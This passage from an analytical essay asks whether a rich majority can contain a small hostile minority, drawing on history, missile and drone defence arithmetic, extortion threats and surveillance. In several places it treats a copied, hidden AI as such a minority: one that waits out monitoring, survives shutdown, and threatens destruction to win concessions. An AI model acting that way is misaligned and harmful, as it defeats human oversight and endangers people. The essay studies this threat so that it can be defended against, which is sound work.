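Much poorer states have occasionally overrun rich ones. Song China is the most striking case. Around 1100 the Song dynasty ruled roughly 100 million people and probably had the most advanced economy in the world. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that China made 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, though some later historians think this figure is too high. The army nominally had around a million men.

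The Jurchen, a people from the forests of Manchuria, numbered a few million at most. In 1114 they rebelled against the Liao empire, which lay between them and the Song. The Song allied with the Jurchen to recover land it had long claimed from the Liao. The Liao had fallen by 1125, and the Jurchen then attacked the Song. They besieged the Song capital, Kaifeng, early in 1126 and left in return for a huge ransom and a promise of territory. The Song court then sent home many of the troops who had come to relieve the city. The Jurchen returned that winter, took Kaifeng in January 1127 and carried off the emperor and his father. They now controlled northern China, thirteen years after their revolt began.

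The Song spent its wealth on the wrong things for this war, or spent it too late. The best pasture lay outside its borders, so it never had enough good horses, and its infantry fared badly against cavalry on the open plain around the capital. Its emperors feared ambitious generals and kept them weak. By 1127 the Jurchen were also much stronger than they had been in 1114, because they had taken over the Liao's horsemen, officials and Chinese subjects. The dynasty survived in the south and was still richer than its conquerors, but under a treaty of the early 1140s it paid them 250,000 ounces of silver and 250,000 bolts of silk a year.

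The Mongol conquest of the Song is a weaker example than it first appears, because the Song may have had no advantage over the Mongol empire by the time it was defeated. Mongolia had perhaps a million people when Genghis Khan united it in 1206, and the Song had many times more. War between them began in 1235 and lasted 44 years. By the decisive siege of Xiangyang, from 1268 to 1273, the Mongols also ruled northern China and much of Central Asia and Persia. They attacked the city with Chinese infantry and river fleets, and engineers from the Middle East built the stone-throwing machines that broke its defences.

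Song China, the richest state in the region, twice made the mistake of helping an aggressor absorb a neighbour. It helped the Jurchen against the Liao, then helped the Mongols finish off the Jurchen state in 1234. A small aggressor grows as it absorbs its neighbours one at a time. For a majority that expects to win because it has more resources, the dangerous period may therefore come early, when the minority is still fighting someone else.

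On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers killed 2,977 people in the United States. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the attacks cost $400,000 to $500,000, and the CIA estimated that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year in total. The United States was spending about $300 billion a year on its armed forces, ten thousand times al-Qaeda's budget, but hardly any of that money went towards keeping passengers with knives out of cockpits.

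The Costs of War project estimates that the wars and security measures that followed the September 11 attacks cost about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. That is $16 million for each dollar the attackers spent. Osama bin Laden made a similar comparison in a 2004 video, boasting that he would bleed America into bankruptcy. But the figure is a poor guide to the cost of defence. It includes the invasion of Iraq, a country that had no part in the attacks. Preventing another hijacking of the same kind was far cheaper. Mark Stewart and John Mueller, who study the costs and benefits of security spending, estimate that stronger cockpit doors on American airliners cost about $40 million a year.

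The method began to fail that same morning. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by phone what had happened to the others and attacked the hijackers. The plane crashed in a field 77 minutes after the first plane hit New York, without reaching Washington. Until then, crews and passengers had assumed that hijackers wanted hostages and that it was safest to cooperate. The attack depended on that assumption, and no amount of money could have restored it once people knew better.

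A majority can learn this quickly only if it is still able to after the first attack. The September 11 hijackers killed about one American in 95,000. That was a terrible crime and a serious failure of defence, but the harm was far below the level that containment is meant to prevent. If the first successful use of a new method kills a tenth of the population, there may be nobody able to apply the lesson.

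### Why weak sides rarely attack

Failed defences are rare in the record partly because weak actors seldom attack strong ones. In a book on such attacks, T. V. Paul counted just 20 wars between 394 BC and 1993 that the weaker side started, even though he required a power ratio of only two to one. Eleven of them are among the nearly 200 wars in Arreguín-Toft's 2001 data. Wars started by the weaker side tend to be attempts to seize and hold something limited. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 to cripple the American fleet while it conquered South-East Asia, and Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 to regain a foothold in Sinai.

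Weak states that start wars usually think they have found a way to win, which makes the statistics hard to interpret. Suppose 95 of 100 hostile groups see no way to win and do nothing, while the other five attack and three of them succeed. The success rate is 60% among the groups that attacked but 3% among all the hostile groups. The 60% figure applies if the enemy has already decided to attack, and otherwise the 3% figure does.

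Selection of this kind may also explain part of Biddle's coin-flip result. Beckley, following the historian Geoffrey Blainey, thinks most wars begin because both sides believe they can win. When one side is obviously stronger, the other often gives way without a fight, so the case never appears in a list of wars. The wars that do occur disproportionately involve misleading measures of strength or disagreement about them. A measure that is poor at predicting who wins wars might therefore still be useful for predicting who backs down.

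Lists of wars leave out many failed defences too. Arreguín-Toft's data include only conflicts that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so they omit both plots that the police broke up and terrorist attacks that succeeded.

The weak rarely attack the strong, which suggests that strength deters them and is some comfort to a rich majority. But deterrence works only if the opponent fears defeat and openings are scarce. Scarcity matters less when the opponent is patient. If there is a 5% chance each year that a gap the minority could use appears in the majority's defences, the chance of at least one over twenty years is 64%. Most historical attackers could not wait that long, because their leaders aged, their money ran out or their enemies found them. A minority that can stay hidden with little effort, as a copied AI might, could wait until a gap appeared.

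### The war in Ukraine

Ukraine's economy was about a tenth the size of Russia's when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv in the first weeks, and by the end of 2025 Russia held about a fifth of the country. It gained roughly 5,000 square kilometres that year, less than 1% of Ukraine.

*Deficiency of Disparity*, which uses the war in Ukraine as one of its cases, argues that comparisons of GDP assume both sides mobilise completely, and ignore how ready each army is and how well it can operate away from home. Military spending in 2023 supports the point about mobilisation. Russia's GDP was about 11 times Ukraine's, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia spent only 1.7 times as much on its military, $109 billion to Ukraine's $65 billion, because Ukraine devoted 37% of its GDP to the war and Russia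 about 6%. Ukraine also received at least $35 billion in military aid that year, which brings the ratio down to 1.1 to 1.

These ratios understate Russia's position somewhat, since its soldiers and shells cost much less than Western ones. Its spending then rose to about $149 billion in 2024, while Ukraine's stayed at $65 billion. Russia has also received shells and troops from North Korea, drone designs from Iran and electronic parts from China. Cheap drones have made it hard for either army to gather a large force without being seen.

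Russian and Ukrainian losses resemble those of Grant and Lee in 1864. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties, including up to 325,000 dead, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead. Russia's casualties were at least twice Ukraine's. But Russia has around 145 million people, and the Ukrainian government controls territory with perhaps 30 million, so Ukraine's casualties were about twice as heavy in proportion to population.

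Russia was losing around 35,000 people a month in 2025, but its officials claimed to have signed up more than 400,000 recruits over the year, roughly enough to replace those losses. It paid them large bonuses, and its economic growth fell from over 4% in 2024 to about 1% in 2025. Attrition at these rates slowly favours Russia, as long as it can keep finding recruits and Ukraine's aid doesn't grow.

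That aid has depended on political decisions in other countries. According to the Kiel Institute, a German research institute that tracks it, governments had allocated about €267 billion by the end of 2024, roughly half of it military. In 2025 the United States almost stopped making new contributions, and European governments increased theirs enough to replace most of the American military aid. That December the European Union agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027. Each year's share is worth about a quarter of Ukraine's annual output, so the EU's decision could change the ratio of resources between the two sides more than any battle of the previous year had.

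Mack's argument about unequal stakes does not easily explain Russia's failure to conquer Ukraine. Russia's government treated the war as vital, raised military spending to around 7% of GDP and accepted losses that no American president could have survived politically. It still had not subdued Ukraine by the end of 2025. Unequal stakes may explain why Ukraine put a third of its economy into the war, but a lack of Russian will can't explain Russia's lack of progress. Outside aid and the strength of prepared defences seem to have mattered more.

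The same war looks different if the majority includes the countries that support Ukraine. The United States, the European Union and Britain have a combined GDP of over $50 trillion, more than 20 times Russia's. Russia still attacked a country that this coalition wanted to protect, killed tens of thousands of its people and did damage that the World Bank expects to cost more than $500 billion to repair. The coalition had enough wealth to outspend Russia several times over, but its aid through 2024 came to about 0.2% of its GDP a year, less than Russia spent on its armed forces. Fear of Russia's nuclear weapons also kept Ukraine's supporters from sending their own troops, and Ukraine had to fight at close to even odds.

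## Active defence when a few successful strikes are enough

Active defence means destroying an attacker's weapons before they reach their targets. It can work well and still let many through. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, a record at the time. The Ukrainian air force said that it stopped 747 of them, or 92%, and that 54 drones and nine missiles hit their targets. Ukraine could survive that because a drone of this kind usually damages one building. But a single nuclear warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

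### How many interceptors it takes

Suppose an enemy fires ten nuclear warheads and the defence stops each one with a probability of 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 99%, the defence has to stop each warhead with a probability of 0.999.

The defender can get there by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor works with probability *p* and the defender fires *n* at each of *w* warheads, the chance of stopping them all is

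(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)ʷ

If each interceptor works half the time, firing ten at each warhead gives that warhead a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through, which is just good enough. The table gives the number of interceptors needed for a 99% chance of stopping every warhead.

| Each interceptor works | Against 10 warheads | Against 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 100 (10 each) | 1,400 (14 each) |
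| 80% of the time | 50 (5 each) | 600 (6 each) |
| 90% of the time | 30 (3 each) | 400 (4 each) |

When the attacker builds ten times as many warheads, the defender needs more than ten times as many interceptors, because each warhead now has to be less likely to get through.

These numbers also depend on interceptors failing independently. Suppose they work 70% of the time in good conditions and 30% of the time in bad ones, and the two conditions are equally likely. They work half the time on average, but the defender needs 18 per warhead instead of ten, because bad conditions affect all of them at once. If there is a 2% chance that a design flaw disables every interceptor, adding more can't raise the defender's chance of success above 98%. The American Physical Society's study group likewise says that extra shots won't help the American system if its interceptors share a flaw or can't tell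 a warhead from the objects around it.

A defender can save many interceptors by firing one at a time and stopping after a hit, a method known as shoot-look-shoot. If each interceptor works half the time, the defender would use about two per warhead on average, but would still need more in reserve in case several miss in a row. The method requires enough time between shots and a sensor that can confirm a hit. According to the American Physical Society, the United States has never tested its main system this way and does not appear to have such a sensor.

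Decoys raise the defender's costs further. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that look the same to the defender, the defender has to fire at ten objects for each warhead. A defence that needed 100 interceptors against ten warheads would then need 1,000.

### Nitze's rule

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, set out conditions for the missile shield Reagan wanted to build. The shield had to survive a direct attack and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding more defence had to cost less than adding enough offence to overcome it. Otherwise the Soviet Union could respond to each new layer of the shield by building more missiles, and would spend less than the United States.

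Nitze's second condition amounts to requiring a cost-exchange ratio below 1. That makes sense for two superpowers with similar military budgets, but a much richer side can keep up at a higher ratio. At a ratio of *c*, the defender can keep up as long as it spends more than *c* times as much as the attacker. If a majority with 99% of the resources commits 2% of its share, and a minority with the other 1% commits 80% of its share, the majority spends about 2.5 times as much and can keep up at ratios up to about 2.5.

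Meeting Nitze's rule doesn't guarantee safety either. Even if an interceptor costs a tenth as much as a missile, when the defender can stop at most 95% of missiles, an attacker that fires ten still has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

### The United States against North Korea

The Bank of Korea estimates that North Korea's output in 2024 was around $32 billion. American output was about $29 trillion, some 900 times as much. North Korea probably spends about a quarter of its output on its armed forces, so the gap in military spending is smaller, but still more than 100 to 1.

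The American Physical Society's study group asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten fired in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It left out missiles with multiple or manoeuvring warheads, although North Korea is working on both. Even on this easier problem, the group judged that American capabilities are low and will probably stay low throughout. The United States has spent about $400 billion, in 2020 prices, on missile defence over more than 65 years. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the 2022 edition of the study.

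The main American system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" meant to collide with a warhead during the 20 to 30 minutes it coasts through space. In tests, the interceptors have hit slightly more than half the time. Firing four at each of ten warheads would use 40 of the 44, and if each interceptor works half the time, the chance of stopping all ten warheads is about 52%.

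That calculation leaves out decoys, which are especially effective in space. With almost no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A metal-coated balloon can look like a warhead to radar, and the attacker can also put the real warhead inside a balloon. The study group thinks that countries capable of building long-range missiles can probably do both. North Korea could also attack or blind the radars that track the warheads. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across, and radars would struggle to track anything behind it. North Korea's largest test was a fraction of that size, but the group still thinks the country is capable of this kind of attack.

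The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rejects Israel's successes as evidence that an American shield would work, because the interceptors in Israel's best-known systems mostly work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind, and the missiles they face are much slower than intercontinental ones. In a 2024 attack on Israeli air bases, Israeli and American defences stopped perhaps 60% to 80% of the medium-range missiles, according to an estimate that the American Physical Society cites. Even an 80% success rate would give only an 11% chance of stopping all of ten nuclear warheads.

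North Korea is strong evidence that even a very large economic lead does not automatically protect a country. It is weaker evidence about what the United States could achieve with a serious effort, because the United States has been spending roughly $10 billion a year on active defence, only about 0.03% of its output.

### What a bigger effort would cost

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome. His administration puts its cost at about $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The figures may differ partly because they measure different things. The official figure covers only ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*,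 and CBO had to assume a plausible design because the Pentagon has not published one.

About 60% of CBO's total pays for interceptors in orbit. These would hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning and before they can release decoys, which avoids the worst problem with the existing system. But the boost phase lasts only three to five minutes, so the interceptors have to be close by, in low orbits, where satellites don't stay above one country. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, CBO's design needs 7,800 of them to take two shots at each of ten missiles, because as few as 20 may be within range at any moment. Thin air at those heights also drags the satellites down within about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes roughly 30,000 satellites at $22 million each. Cheaper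 rockets would help very little, because launches are less than 5% of the cost.

The whole space layer costs $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles it can engage. South Korea's main defence research institute estimated in 2022 that a North Korean intercontinental missile costs $20 million to $30 million. Even at $30 million, the United States would spend about 2,500 times as much per missile as North Korea, which is more than the ratio between their economies. If North Korea could launch 20 missiles at once instead of ten, the United States would need roughly twice as many satellites.

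This comparison is somewhat unfair to the defence, because the price of the missile leaves out the warhead and the launcher. North Korea also can't expand its arsenal as fast as its budget alone would allow, because it can make enough nuclear material for only about three to seven more weapons a year, according to estimates cited by the American Physical Society. The United States could afford CBO's system, which would cost about $60 billion a year, or 0.2% of its output, but it could not easily afford to keep enlarging the space layer in response to each new batch of missiles.

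Even then, it would not be safe behind the space layer. If each interceptor worked 80% of the time, two shots would have a 96% chance of stopping a missile, and the chance of stopping all ten would be about 66%. The other layers would have to stop any that got through. Newer missiles may be even harder to intercept. North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for an estimated 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the older Hwasong-15, so an interceptor has much less time to reach it.

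Ground-based defences are much cheaper. New Space Economy's breakdown of CBO's figures puts the cost of three sites for long-range interceptors at $46 billion over 20 years. An older CBO estimate, reported in the Arms Control Association's *CBO Projects Skyrocketing Missile Defense Costs*, put 40 more interceptors of the existing kind at $5 billion, or $125 million each. Firing four of them at one missile would cost about 17 to 25 times as much as the missile. The United States could afford to keep adding these interceptors for a long time, but decoys may fool them. The space layer is supposed to avoid that problem, but at thousands of times the attacker's cost.

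General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has objected to outside cost estimates, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The final design may well be smaller or cleverer than the one CBO priced. He has also acknowledged that Golden Dome's scale and affordability are still unknown, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

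Building a shield can also increase the threat before the shield gives much protection. The American Physical Society's study group observes that a shield protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but rivals start reacting to it immediately. If the majority takes ten years to build one, the minority can use those years to prepare. Russia has announced new weapons designed to get past American defences, and China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. CBO expects that a country like North Korea might respond to CBO's notional system with more missiles or better countermeasures.

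### Drones and the interceptors that stop them

The cost of defence has changed fastest where attackers use cheap drones. Most estimates of the price of the Iranian-designed Shahed, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target, lie between $20,000 and $70,000. These are rough prices for some of the weapons that defenders have used against it, compared with a Shahed at $35,000:

| Defensive weapon | Price of one shot | Cost per dollar of drone |
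|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million | $114 |
| Navy SM-2 missile | $2.1 million | $60 |
| Laser-guided APKWS rocket | $30,000 | $0.86 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | $0.07 |

In the Red Sea, the US Navy first used the expensive weapons on this list. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, started attacking ships there in late 2023. Over the 15 months to January 2025, American warships fired about 120 SM-2s and 80 of the larger SM-6s, which cost around $4 million each. Together these missiles cost well over $500 million. The Navy protected its own ships, and a $2 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $2 billion destroyer. But most container lines continued to avoid the route, and in July 2025 the Houthis sank two merchant ships within a few days. By then American fighter jets were also shooting down drones with APKWS rockets, which are unguided rockets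 fitted with a guidance kit. These brought the price of a shot down to roughly that of the drone.

Ukraine has gone further. It could never get enough Patriots to use them on Shaheds, so it used machine guns, jamming and, increasingly, small drones that ram other drones or explode beside them. If a crew needs three interceptor drones to bring down one Shahed, it spends about $7,500 to destroy something worth $35,000, which easily satisfies Nitze's rule. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said interceptor drones made more than 70% of the Shahed kills around Kyiv in February 2026. The $7,500 excludes the cost of radars and trained crews, and Russia has begun to use jet-powered Shaheds that most interceptor drones can't catch. Still, the change supports Garfinkel and Dafoe's suspicion that drones would suit defenders better than missiles do.

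The Gulf states had no such cheap layer ready when Iran fired missiles and drones at them after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The United Arab Emirates said it had detected more than 800 drones in the first few days and stopped about 93% of them. Ukraine's President Zelensky claimed that countries in the region used more than 800 Patriot interceptors in three days, most of them presumably against missiles. At $4 million each, 800 interceptors cost over $3 billion, and they outnumber the roughly 620 PAC-3 MSEs that Lockheed Martin made in all of 2025. The company had agreed in January to raise production to 2,000 a year, but over seven years. Money alone could not refill the stocks in time, and Ukraine sent specialists to the Gulf to advise on cheaper methods.

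The gap has hardly narrowed for ballistic missiles. They are far too fast for interceptor drones, and Ukraine still relies on Patriots to stop them. The interception rate a defender has paid for can also fall sharply within weeks. In 2025 Russia modified its missiles to manoeuvre in the last moments of flight, and Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August to 6% in September, according to an analysis in the Financial Times.

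Lasers may eventually help, since a shot costs a few dollars in electricity. Israel's armed forces received their first operational Iron Beam laser in December 2025. But lasers have a short range, work poorly in cloud and have to stay on each target for several seconds.

Even a cheap interceptor has to be near the place it protects. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that defending 100 American sites against small drones would cost $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year to operate, and that the cost would rise in proportion to the number of sites. At that rate, defending 10,000 sites would cost $740 billion before operating costs. A defender whose interceptors each cost less than the drones they destroy may therefore still spend far more than the attacker in total.

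### Turning a weak point into a threat

A minority can gain concessions from a majority with an imperfect defence just by threatening to attack. In one of Christiano's exceptions to strategy-stealing, agents with 1% of the world's resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. The majority can't gain by making the same threat, because it has far more to lose.

How much the minority could extract depends on how good the defence is. Let *q* be the chance that the minority will attack and succeed if the majority refuses. A majority that cares only about its expected share keeps 0.99 × (1 − *q*) by refusing and 0.5 by agreeing, so it should refuse unless *q* is more than about 49.5%. But a cleverer minority would ask for less. If *q* is 2%, the majority does better by giving the minority an extra 1% of the world's resources, doubling its share, than by refusing. The most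 the majority should give up is 0.99 × *q*, or just under 2%.

By this reasoning, a defence that lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 2% is very valuable, even though 2% is still a terrible risk. With it, the most the majority should pay to avoid an attack falls from about half of its resources to about a fiftieth. In practice people would probably pay more than this, since they value their lives more than an equivalent share of resources. But paying one group may lead others to make the same demand, and the first group may demand more.

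The historical record suggests that this sort of extortion is harder than it sounds. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to get an opponent to give something up. States with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than states without them. A plausible reason is that carrying out a nuclear threat would be disastrous for the state that made it, and its opponents knew this. In Christiano's example, too, agents who destroy the world lose their own 1%.

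Threats work better for keeping what one already has. According to American government assessments cited by the American Physical Society, North Korea built its nuclear weapons mainly to stop other countries from overthrowing its rulers. Even before it had them, it could threaten Seoul with artillery. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994 but negotiated instead, partly because it feared a war that would have killed very large numbers of South Koreans. The United States has still not disarmed North Korea, whose economic output is about a nine-hundredth of its own. This is a discouraging precedent for a majority that plans to shut down a hostile minority.

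### Fragile people and reckless opponents

Christiano also argues that the majority's position is worse than its wealth suggests because people are fragile and have to stay alive to enjoy their share of the future, or even to decide what to do with it. They need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI that wants to cover a distant planet with factories can survive the loss of any particular body, and its goal stays the same if it is switched off for a century. The majority therefore has to spend part of its wealth protecting its people, while the minority may only have to protect a few copies of a program and some means of running it.

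His other concern is that some agents may not mind destruction as much as humans do. Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of giving whoever takes it control of everything and a 90% chance of destroying the world. A minority that holds 1% and cares only about its expected share should take the gamble, because its expected share rises from 1% to 10%. If the majority took the same gamble, its expected share would fall from 99% to 10%. The smaller the minority's share, the worse the odds it will accept, so reducing that share from 1% to 0.1% may make it more reckless.

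An actor that wants destruction is worse still, because it gains nothing by holding back. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) argues that researchers have studied dangerous weapons much more than the people who might use them. It compares a world where nearly everyone has access to weapons that could destroy it with one where such weapons are scarce. The first world may be safer if nobody there wants to use the weapons and somebody in the second does.

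### What the majority can do about a threat

The usual response to a nuclear threat is to threaten retaliation, and the United States relies on this to deter even North Korea. Deterrence fails if the opponent has nothing to lose or the majority can't identify the attacker. The majority can sometimes give an opponent something to lose, such as a secure share of resources in return for inspections. But then it has to tolerate the minority instead of eliminating it, and the minority has to believe the promise.

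Refusing to bargain removes the gain from making threats, at least if the majority has a reputation for sticking to its refusal. Evidence from kidnapping supports this. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, 2016) estimates that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. But a government that refuses to pay survives a kidnapping that ends badly, whereas a majority that refuses to give in to threats to destroy the world has to be right every time that the threat is a bluff. Refusal also doesn't stop an actor that wants the destruction itself and makes no demands.

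Dispersal and hardening can protect a country regardless of what its opponent wants. If a country's government, food stocks and vaccine factories are all in one place, one strike can destroy them. The country could instead spread them over ten sites, each with enough to rebuild from. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of destroying each site, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.1%. Hardening, or making a target difficult to damage, lowers the chance that each site is destroyed. Switzerland, for example, has about nine million shelter places, roughly enough for its entire population.

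These measures are better at preventing extinction than at preventing a catastrophe. A country can spread out its warehouses quite cheaply, but it can't empty its cities. People also have to reach a shelter in time, and a missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Shelters would save many of those who got inside, but the city would still be destroyed. Dispersal also helps little if all ten sites share a weakness, such as the same software.

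That leaves pre-emption, or striking first. It works regardless of the opponent's motives, but only if it destroys nearly everything. If the minority has ten launchers and a surprise attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one, at least one survives about 40% of the time. Mobile launchers are very hard to hit. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. North Korea now has launchers that travel by road and is developing others that travel by rail.

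Pre-emption can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. A minority that was content to keep its 1% has little reason to hold back once it is attacked, and if it expects an attack, it has a reason to strike first. The case for pre-emption is much stronger against an actor that will attack regardless, because that actor would not have held back anyway.

A working defence improves the majority's odds further. If a strike destroys each of ten launchers with a probability of 0.95, and the defence independently stops each surviving warhead with the same probability, the chance that nothing gets through rises from about 60% to about 97.5%. Both figures assume the majority knows where all ten launchers are. If it has missed an eleventh, only the defence can stop that launcher's warhead, and the chance that nothing gets through falls to about 93%.

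## Monitoring to find a minority that hides

A majority that wants to destroy the minority's launchers or close its laboratory has to find them first. Monitoring has four steps. The majority has to observe the activity, through some trace picked up by a camera, an informant or a computer log. It then has to detect the plot by recognising that trace among the innocent ones, attribute the plot to whoever is behind it, and act before the attack happens.

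The chance of stopping a plot is the product of the chances of success at each step. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, the majority stops 66% of plots. If it then buys enough sensors to observe everything, it still stops only 73%, because the other three steps are no more reliable than before. If it can attribute only one plot in ten, it stops at most one in ten, however much it spends on the other steps.

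Delays add up in a similar way. Suppose the minority needs 60 days to prepare an attack. If the majority takes 20 days to notice, 30 to work out who is responsible and 15 to organise a raid, the police arrive five days late. Halving any one of these delays would get them there in time.

A 99 to 1 advantage is of little use until the majority has completed all four steps. The majority can't arrest, switch off or strike first against an enemy it hasn't identified.

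### A thousand false alarms

Hostile actors are hard to pick out because nearly everyone is harmless. Suppose there are a million actors, ten of them hostile, and a detector flags 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That would be extraordinarily accurate for a test of intentions. On average it would flag 9.9 hostile actors and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

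In general, if a fraction *b* of all actors are hostile, and the detector flags a fraction *s* of the hostile actors and a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the chance that a flagged actor is hostile is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The fraction *b* is called the base rate, and people often forget about it when they hear that a test is "99% accurate". In the example, the detector is 990 times as likely to flag a hostile actor as a harmless one. But harmless actors outnumber hostile ones by about 100,000 to 1, so the detector raises about 101 false alarms for each correct flag.

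If one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, misses matter more than false alarms. A detector that has a 99% chance of flagging each hostile actor has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of flagging all ten, so there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one gets past. To reduce that to 1%, the detector would have to flag 99.9% of them, the same standard a missile defence has to meet against ten warheads.

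The majority may not know how good its detector is. To be 95% confident that the detector misses no more than 1% of hostile actors, the majority would have to test it on about 300 of them and catch every one. Nobody has records of 300 groups that were preparing a global catastrophe. The majority can ask its own staff to pose as attackers, but they may not behave as real attackers would.

### What more money buys

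A rich majority can deal with the false alarms by hiring more analysts. If an analyst needs two weeks to investigate each flag, 40 analysts can investigate all 1,010 in a year, and 500 can do it in about a month.

The majority can also pay for a second check. Suppose it runs another detector, equally good and independent of the first, on everyone the first one flagged, and investigates only those flagged by both. This leaves about one false alarm, and 91% of the remaining flags are correct. But each hostile actor now has two chances to escape detection, so the chance of catching all ten falls from 90% to 82%.

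With enough analysts, the majority would do better to run both detectors on everybody and investigate anyone either one flags. This produces about 2,000 false alarms, but the chance of missing at least one of the ten falls from nearly 10% to 0.1%. In this case, the majority can reduce its risk by spending more, as the argument for containment requires.

That result depends on the two detectors missing different people. Suppose the first misses 1% of hostile actors because they leave no trace of the kind it detects. If the second relies on the same kind of trace, it misses them too, and the chance of catching all ten stays at 90%. A third detector of this kind or another thousand analysts won't help, because there is no record to examine. The majority needs a different kind of signal, such as an informant inside the group where it previously had only phone records. Sometimes no such signal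 exists, for example if one person is planning alone and has not yet bought or said anything unusual.

Hostile groups can also learn what a detector looks for and stop doing it, so a catch rate that was accurate last year may greatly overstate what the detector catches this year.

### Bostrom's proposal for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes what it might take to monitor almost everything. He imagines someone discovering an easy way to destroy a city with materials available everywhere. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to do it whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and the police would have to stop them while they were still preparing.

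His most extreme illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI examines the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a police unit or a drone. This would cover all four steps. Attribution would be especially easy, because each tag would identify its wearer.

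Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly as much as the minority's entire share in the 99-to-1 case. The $140 is an assumption about what such tags might cost in the future. But he thinks the system may soon be affordable and might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

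The majority could therefore probably afford to observe nearly everyone, but it would still have to detect the plotters. Applied to eight billion people, the detector in the earlier example would miss about 80 of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly flag eight million other people. To have a 99% chance of missing nobody, it would need a miss rate no higher than about one in 800,000. Bostrom says that whether such policing is feasible depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can distinguish them from things people should be free to do.

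Acting on the detector's errors would mean imprisoning innocent people. Bostrom mentions locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been lost, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If ten people in a million are hostile, the detector flags innocent people and plotters in almost exactly that ratio. If one in a million is hostile, it flags about a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Imprisoning everyone it flags would put eight million innocent people in prison, and the world's prisons hold about 11 million people today.

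The other main objection, which Bostrom raises himself, is that a despot could use the system to crush opposition, or an intolerant majority could use it to force its views on everyone else. Futurism points out that people have already abused much weaker surveillance systems, and quotes Bostrom telling a TED audience that there are "massive risks". Bostrom does not conclude in his essay whether the benefits would outweigh these risks.

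A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom's essay, defends Bostrom by saying he claims only that such surveillance would be necessary if a single misuse of some technology could kill billions, not that such a technology exists. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, and says he has yet to see data showing it. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases will lead to bad policies.

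Abuse of the monitoring system would threaten containment as well as liberty. If a hostile minority took over the Panopticon, it could watch everybody who might stop it and hide its own preparations. The majority would have to defend the system at least as well as anything the system monitors, and would need the AI that examines the recordings to be loyal.

### How Japan missed Aum Shinrikyo

The police can also miss a group that leaves plenty of traces. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that expected the end of the world and tried to make weapons of mass destruction. By high estimates, it had around a billion dollars, less than Japan's economy produced every two hours in the mid-1990s.

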